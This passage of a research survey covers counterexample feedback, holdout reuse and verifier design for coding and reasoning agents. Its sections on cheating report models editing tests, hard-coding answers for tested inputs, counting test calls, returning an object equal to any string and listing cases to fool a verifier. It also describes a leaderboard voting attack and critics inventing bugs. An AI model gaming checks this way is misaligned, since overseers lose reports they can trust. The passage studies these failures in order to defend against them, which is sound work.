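After ten rounds of 100-bit counterexamples, the bound allows a candidate that passes every hidden test to fail on up to 59% of new inputs. A thousand rounds of one-bit answers give the same figure. The actual failure rate may be far lower. An agent that responds to [-3, -1] by correcting the starting value has learned something true about all lists, but the bound counts those bits the same way as bits used to add an exception. The bound does not apply to complete verifiers, whose acceptance covers every input.

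*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this argument and also uses limited disclosure to design a *reusable holdout*. The analyst works on training data and can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. One such algorithm, Thresholdout, checks whether a result is similar on the two datasets. If so, the analyst learns only that the results are close. If not, the analyst gets an estimate with noise deliberately added. The number of questions the analyst can safely ask then grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

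### Overfitting to a score

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies similar reasoning to machine learning competitions, where teams submit entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its Ladder mechanism releases a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the released score can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many entries a team submits. The possible error therefore grows roughly as $(\log k)^{1/3}$ with the number of entries $k$, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as $\sqrt{k}$.

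They also showed how to exploit an ordinary leaderboard without seeing any test cases. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions and keeps the sets that score above half. Each of these is right slightly more often than wrong on the scored questions, and a majority vote combines the small advantages. In their simulation, the leaderboard scored 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The final entry scored well above chance on those 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

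*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs to maintain its protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents that pool their results would presumably create the same problem.

More detailed scores also weaken it. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ran a voting attack like Blum and Hardt's on four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task only if no earlier submission was at least as good on every task. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

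| Result of the attack | Overall score | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and fresh tests, 90th percentile (points) | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Trials in which the attacker came first on the reused tests only | 49% | 95% |

These were per-task scores, not counterexamples, but they support the idea that richer feedback makes overfitting easier. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers run into the problem.

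Ordinary use seems much safer than these attacks. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop machine learning models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each model improved on the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Little information leaked because most of the answers were "no". Seven improvements in 50 attempts can occur in only about 14 million patterns, which take 24 bits to encode instead of 50.

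The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the measured result was more than 10% better than on fresh data. One bit of feedback may also not be enough for some tasks. These agents could try many familiar ways to improve a model, but an agent that can't see why its `largest` program fails may have no idea what to change.

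### Language models that cheat on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by changing the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the task description. In one version, a single expected output was wrong. For example, a test might require -3 as the largest number in [-3, -1]. In the other, the tests required two different results for the same case. The models were told to follow the description, so any program that passed had violated the specification.

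GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks whose tests required one wrong output, and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, where the problems are shorter, it passed only 2.9% of those whose tests required one wrong output. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote exceptions for the tested inputs, or counted the test's calls to a function so that they could return a different answer the second time. One of GPT-5's solutions returned an object that counted as equal to any string.

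Letting the models resubmit with feedback on the failed tests raised their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. The content of the feedback may not have caused the extra cheating, because the models also got more attempts and could already read the test files before the first one. The cheating rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, because honest success was impossible on the contradictory ones.

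Zhong and colleagues found several ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated it but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented edits, though a model could still write exceptions for particular tests. When GPT-5 could stop and ask for human help, its cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests also reduced its cheating on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, from 92% under a loose prompt to 1%.

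In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in tasks that agents can solve honestly. Agents had to build 30 large programs, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, one visible test might join tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

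Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close these gaps. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the test inputs.

The gap can include ordinary mistakes as well as *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task. For example, an agent can build two features that work separately but connect them incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, so their label is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) explicitly rejects treating the whole gap this way. It counts a solution as a hack only if the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that won't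 work in other cases.

### Listing cases to earn a reward

A model can also learn to hard-code when its only feedback in training is a number. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. An ordinary verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether each train in the task got the right label.

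To catch answers that list names instead of stating a real rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept everything else the same. Only a real rule still works after this change. In 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave four answers that passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one, and the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. More thinking made the problem worse for GPT-5 mini, which gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

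None of the models without RLVR produced such answers. But Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models with known RLVR training also produced none. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renaming check. The first copy's scores on the two checks diverged around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, while the second copy's scores stayed together.

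Harder tasks led to more listing here, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Both results make sense if models turn to shortcuts when honest work is unlikely to succeed. As the train puzzles get harder, finding the rule becomes less likely, but listing the trains stays easy. In ImpossibleBench, honest work never succeeds, so extra difficulty only makes it harder to understand the code well enough to cheat.

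Helff and colleagues' model could list individual trains because the task description already contained every case that the verifier would check. The reward gave it no information about them. Counterexample feedback creates the same opportunity by revealing the cases one at a time. If the test cases stay secret, a model in training has to find a loophole by trial and error, as the model that learned to write "Certainly" did. This is slower, but training then stores the shortcut in the weights, where it can affect later tasks, whereas a hard-coded exception affects only the program that contains it.

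The loophole doesn't have to involve test cases either. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that a verifier may accept printed output as proof that a function works, and recommends attacking the verifier with faulty answers before training starts. Training on revealed tests doesn't always produce hard-coding, since SDPO's programs usually passed new tests for the same problems.

### Which defences work

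One option is to use each test only once. A developer can split 1,000 hidden tests into ten batches of 100 and test each candidate on a batch that had no influence on it. With 95% probability, the gap is then at most 0.16 in every round, however detailed the feedback is. This bound is much lower than the 0.59 for reusing all 1,000 tests with 100-bit counterexamples, but higher than the 0.07 for reusing them with one-bit answers. Fresh tests are therefore most useful when the feedback is detailed or when a program can easily generate new cases. They can still miss a rare fault, because the bound applies to the candidate's failure rate and doesn't rule out occasional failures.

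Developers can also split the tests so that the agent sees counterexamples from 500 of them and only "accepted" or "rejected" from the other 500. After ten such answers, the bound for the hidden half is 0.10, whatever the agent learns from the visible half. This seems the best general arrangement, because the agent still gets the detail it needs for repairs. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested made fewer correct repairs with only a pass-or-fail message, though the samples were small.

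Research agents do considerably worse when they use the same data to guide their search and to choose their final entry. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their competitions when the final entry was chosen by test score instead of the validation score that had guided the search. Agents cannot choose this way in practice, but the difference shows how much a misleading validation score can hurt an agent's results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for deciding when a self-improving agent should adopt a new version of itself. Up to 20.7% of the versions adopted under existing procedures should have been rejected, compared with none under the stricter one.

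A limit on program size rules out long lists of exceptions. The correct `largest` program is shorter than the one with the exception, so a learner that tries short programs first will find the correct one sooner. Padhi and colleagues built a tool that tries small expressions and small grammars before larger ones, and it was five times faster on average than the winner of a 2018 synthesis competition. But some correct programs need special cases, and a strict limit would exclude them. A size limit also gives only a weak statistical guarantee for ordinary code. A program of 200 characters can contain about 1,600 bits, for which the bound with 1,000 tests is 0.75.

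Bertran and colleagues limited the description of the solution instead. One agent summarised its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result without access to the validation data. Most genuine improvements survived in the reproduction, while overfitted ones disappeared. The test flagged every overfitted checkpoint and cleared 91% of the others. It suits machine learning because a few familiar terms can specify most of a good method, which may not be true of an unusual program.

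Checking a family of related cases catches programs that hard-code the answer to a single counterexample. Subtracting 10 from every number in a list lowers its maximum by 10, so a verifier can follow [-3, -1] with [-13, -11]. The hard-coded program is right about the first list but returns 0 for the second. The renamed trains work in the same way, and clustered counterexamples go further by showing the agent the whole family at once. A family can still miss faults that affect all its members equally. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number also passes a test that only checks whether the output falls by 10.

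### When the specification leaves something out

All these defences depend on the specification describing what the developer wants. Suppose it requires only that the result of `largest` be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that always returns infinity meets this requirement, so a complete verifier will find no counterexample and the program will get a full score. Requiring the result to appear in the list fixes this, but the specification still has to cover the empty list, which has no largest number.

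*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in which a language model designed the rules for an online forum from example scenarios. Its designs fitted the scenarios but not the intention until the researchers added examples in which two guests could take over as administrator. In one run, a model working from a written description made a similar mistake, which the researchers fixed with a sentence requiring the forum to promote one of the guests when several were eligible.

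More tests do not help if they all come from the same incomplete understanding of the task. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests that a model invented with tests based on a separate list of rules. The rule-based tests were better at catching mistakes with invalid inputs and unusual cases, and doubling the number of invented tests did not close the gap. But someone still had to think of each rule, and if they missed one, a model could repair every counterexample and earn the highest reward while leaving out something its users needed. Someone would notice the omission only by comparing the program with what they had wanted, perhaps after it failed in use.

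## Can the party that supplies the counterexamples be trusted?

Errors in a faulty test suite are accidental, but counterexamples can also come from a source with its own incentives, such as a language model rewarded in training for reporting faults or a supplier who wants the agent to settle on a particular answer. How much the agent must trust such a source depends first on whether it can check the counterexamples.

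### What an agent can check for itself

Suppose a critic reports that `largest` returns 0 for [-3, -1] and should return -1. Anyone can check what the program returns by running it. Checking what it should return requires some way to work out the right answer, which is easy here. If the critic instead writes only that "the starting value will cause problems", the agent has to believe the critic or investigate.

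When a model writes the tests, the expected output is often the weak point. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) compared tests that models wrote without a target with tests they wrote to break a particular faulty program. The targeted tests exposed errors more often but also gave a wrong expected output more often. The models could find a difficult input without being able to work out the correct output. Tests can also be too lenient. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a finding that tests written after the code tend to copy its faults and catch 14% of them, compared with 25% for independently written tests.

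Some critiques can be made partly checkable. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an image matches a description. A model rewarded only for its verdict can guess, so the method also requires a box around the fault. A fixed rule can score a box but not a written explanation.

### Paying a critic for the right verdict

A proof in ordinary language gives the agent nothing to run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to judge such proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier then read a proof, listed its faults and predicted the score. If $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ is the verifier's, a correctly formatted answer earned

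$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The reward formula does not include the faults the verifier reports. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and experts scored the proof 0. A verifier that predicts 0 earns the full reward whether it identifies the division or objects to a correct step. If inventing a fault is easier than finding one, training may teach the verifier to invent faults. An agent that believed the false objection would rewrite the correct step and leave the division unfixed.

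Shao and colleagues therefore added a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks the first one's analysis. Experts rated a sample of analyses on whether the named faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. Its rating then became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a correct score no longer makes up for an invented fault. If the meta-verifier rates the false objection 0, the whole reward is 0.

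On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could come from analyses that it rates higher but that are no more truthful. Ratings by human experts would have been better evidence.

Adding a second model only helps if its job is easier than the first one's. Shao and colleagues argue that it is, since confirming a named fault takes less skill than finding one. To label new proofs automatically, they had the verifier analyse each proof several times and the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no reported fault survived, it received full marks. They discarded unclear cases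 or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. It still misses any fault that no analysis names.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to be trained to judge them, because otherwise it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with human experts assessing the proofs. These results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

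Two later methods also check the content of critiques during training. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a small set of human critiques to train a "MetaCritic", which checks whether a model's critique covers the points that matter. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic only if the weakness is real, the writer follows the advice, and the answer improves in that respect. Otherwise a critic could earn credit for an improvement it didn't cause.

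### Invented bugs in code review

OpenAI faced the same problem with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to critique programs. Contractors hid bugs in model-written code and described each one, so the people who rated the critiques knew of at least one real bug. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers.

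CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. Training reduced the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints below ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still called the rate "quite high". Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone.

The successor could gather evidence. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. They also chose to miss some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. If a comment is correct with probability $p$, it is worth making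 when

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

Suppose missing a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment only if the probability $p$ that the bug is real is above about 21%. A failing test changes this calculation because software can run it and discard many false alarms before a developer sees them.

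In OpenAI's own use, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. Some of the other comments may still have been correct, since an author can ignore a real but minor fault, and some of the changes may not have fixed a real bug. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for the possibility that, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, it might learn to write faults that its own reviews miss. They have no direct measure of this. Comments on code written entirely by the model led to changes 46% of the time, against 53% for code written by people, and they conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

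### Counterexamples that come with a proof

A proof checker can eliminate invented counterexamples. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to find counterexamples and prove them in Lean. They make practice problems by deleting a condition from a theorem. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, because 2 is a counterexample. One model proposes 2, and another writes a Lean proof that it is even and prime. If no such number existed, Lean would reject every proof.

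Hard problems would rarely yield a reward, so the researchers added a smaller reward for proving that the example violates the deleted condition, as every real counterexample must. Here, that means proving that 2 is not greater than 2. The extra reward raised first-try success on held-out problems from about 43% to 49%.

The drawback is that many real counterexamples probably go unreported because the system can't write the proof. On 1,058 problems drawn from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained system solved 222 on the first try and 302 within nine tries, compared with 127 and 224 for the best existing prover. Some of the problems contain errors, so no system could solve them all. Training only the model that proposes examples raised first-try success from 14.1% to 15.2%, whereas training only the model that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%.

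Lean confirms that some counterexample exists, but the proof may use a different one from the one proposed, so a wrong proposal can still earn a reward. Lean also can't check whether the statement is the intended one. In one of the paper's examples, the original theorem says that a certain term of a sequence is never 523, so a counterexample must make it 523. An earlier draft instead required a sequence where the term was *not* 523, and labelled as correct a model's answer in which it was 0. A valid proof of that statement would not have refuted the theorem.

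In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) use a short Python program to check each counterexample. This is quick and needs no proof, but it works only for claims that Python can decide. A language model wrote the checking programs, so a human expert audited their decisions and confirmed 99 of 101 accepted counterexamples.

Their experiment also shows how easily a model learns to make up counterexamples. After they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate counterexamples to false statements, it said that 70% of the true theorems they tested were false. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the checker, using one of two rewards. The first gave credit only for a valid counterexample, so a wrong one and the answer "none" both scored zero. The second gave partial credit, so a well-formed wrong counterexample scored at least 0.10,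 while "none" received a penalty of 0.20.

| Training | False statements refuted (%) | True theorems recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 |
| Imitation, then reward for valid counterexamples only | 46 | 66 |
| Imitation, then partial credit | 49 | 33 |

After imitation alone, the model recognised no true theorems with the prompt used for this table. Training with either reward made it about equally good at finding real counterexamples, but partial credit also taught it to offer one when none existed. The gap between the two rewards was much smaller and less consistent when the prompt asked directly whether a statement was true or false. Every statement in training was false, so the model was never rewarded for correctly answering "none". The stricter reward worked better because it scored "none" no lower than an incorrect counterexample.

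### When a code writer and a test writer compete

Another way to get good counterexamples is to train a code writer and a test writer against each other. The difficulty is choosing a reward for the test writer that it can't exploit.

| What earns the test writer a reward | How it can exploit the reward |
|---|---|
| Programs pass its tests | Write tests that every program passes |
| Programs fail its tests | Give wrong expected outputs |
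| Its tests are correct | Write only easy tests |

The code writer benefits from easy tests too. If one model plays both roles, it can write weak tests and then pass them. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models for this reason. It does not measure how much a single model would collude, because the single-model version in its main comparison hides the code from the test writer to prevent collusion. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) measured a related effect in a model that judged its own answers. The model drifted towards approving every answer, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

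In Code-A1, half of the test writer's reward depends on whether its tests are valid and half on whether they make programs fail. A trusted solution determines which tests are valid. Rewarding only program failures lowered a combined measure of test quality from 7.14 to 3.94 for the smallest model, and rewarding only validity led to trivial tests. The system also stores tests that the code fails and keeps running them until the code passes, much as CEGIS stores counterexamples. Without these stored tests, the code writer's score on a stricter version of HumanEval fell from 72.7% to 69.7%.

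Letting the test writer read the code added about four points on the same benchmark. Overall, though, the code writer scored only slightly higher than one trained on human-written tests, with 56.95% against 56.23% for the smallest model and 70.72% against 70.37% for the largest.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write tests in two stages. The model first earns rewards for tests that agree with a trusted solution. Once about three quarters of its tests agree, it earns a reward only if the test also makes a wrong program fail. A small model that started with the second stage received almost no reward for long periods.

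Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, reward a test for showing which programs are better. Suppose four programs pass 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% of a set of trusted tests. A new test that only the first two pass earns a reward. A test that all four pass or all four fail earns nothing. A test that only the two worst programs pass also earns nothing, since its expected output is probably wrong. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises a test for each wrong program that passes it.

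All these systems rely on trusted tests or a trusted solution. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes the same dependence in another adversarial system. Competition can make tests harder without making them correct. Without a reference, two models that misread the task in the same way could agree on wrong answers indefinitely.

### Steering with true counterexamples

A supplier can influence the result by choosing which counterexamples to show, even if all of them are true and the agent can check each one.

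Suppose an agent must set a limit, in whole pounds from 0 to 1,000, and flag every payment at or above it for review. Under the specification, it must flag payments of £200 or more and must not flag payments below £100, so any limit from £100 to £200 is correct. The agent always proposes the middle of the limits still possible, so it starts with £500. That limit misses every payment from £200 to £499, and the supplier may return any of them as a counterexample.

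| Missed payment returned | Limits left | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 0 to 200 | £100, accepted |
| £300 | 0 to 300 | £150, accepted |
| £400 | 0 to 400 | £200, accepted |

The supplier can get any correct limit it wants in one round by returning a payment of twice that limit. A supplier who wants few reviews returns £400, and one who wants many returns £200. The order of the counterexamples also matters, because the loop stops at the first correct proposal. If the supplier has two true cases, £400 and £240, the loop ends with a limit of £200 if it shows £400 first and £120 if it shows £240 first.

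Some learners avoid this problem. An agent that starts at £1,000 and always proposes the highest limit still possible will always end at £200, whichever payments the supplier returns. The same is true of any learner that works through a fixed list of candidates and proposes the first one consistent with its stored counterexamples. A true counterexample never removes a correct candidate, so the learner always stops at the first correct one on its list. But the supplier can still prolong the search, as in the sensor task. It can make the agent that proposes the highest limit go through 800 counterexamples, while the agent that proposes the middle never needs more than two.

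A language model usually edits its last attempt based on the failure it was just shown. The party that supplies the counterexamples can therefore probably steer the model, as it can the agent that proposes the middle.

Several guarantees still hold when a hostile supplier chooses which true counterexamples to return, provided it must return one whenever one exists. A consistent learner still finds a correct candidate in a finite space, and the limits on rounds for majority votes and L\* still apply because they already assume the least helpful choice. Angluin and Dohrn's limit no longer applies because it requires random counterexamples, nor does the guarantee that Boetius and colleagues prove for simple networks, which requires the worst violation each time. None of these results determines which correct candidate the learner reaches. If the supplier may also withhold counterexamples, a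 wrong candidate can look correct, so someone else has to make the final check.

Experiments on ordinary training data give some idea of what the selection and order of examples can do. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who changes only the order of a model's training examples. Every example is genuine, which makes the attack hard to notice. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), a hostile ordering at the start of training lowered accuracy modestly, but the model kept learning. Specially constructed examples did more harm, typically leaving accuracy at 86% to 88% after several passes through the data, compared with about 96% for clean training. These attacks were designed to make a model worse, so they don't show how precisely someone could steer a model towards one correct answer over another.

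The developer can easily limit the supplier's influence by requiring that counterexamples be chosen by a fixed rule, such as always returning the smallest missed payment, or by a public random procedure. If it matters where the limit falls between £100 and £200, the developer can also state the limit in the specification.

Someone who controls a scalar reward can do much more damage than someone who supplies counterexamples. They could give the highest reward to a limit of £900, and training would push the agent to ignore payments that the specification says it must flag. The agent can't detect this from the number alone, whereas it can catch a false counterexample by checking it. The comparison changes if others can recompute the reward, because they can then catch a false one. If the reward is the share of tests passed, honestly reported, every limit from £100 to £200 gets full marks, so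 the supplier can't favour one of them, although whoever picks the tests can leave gaps that let wrong limits through. A supplier who honestly reports only "accepted" or "rejected" has no choice about what to send, while an honest supplier of counterexamples can choose from 300 missed payments in the first round.
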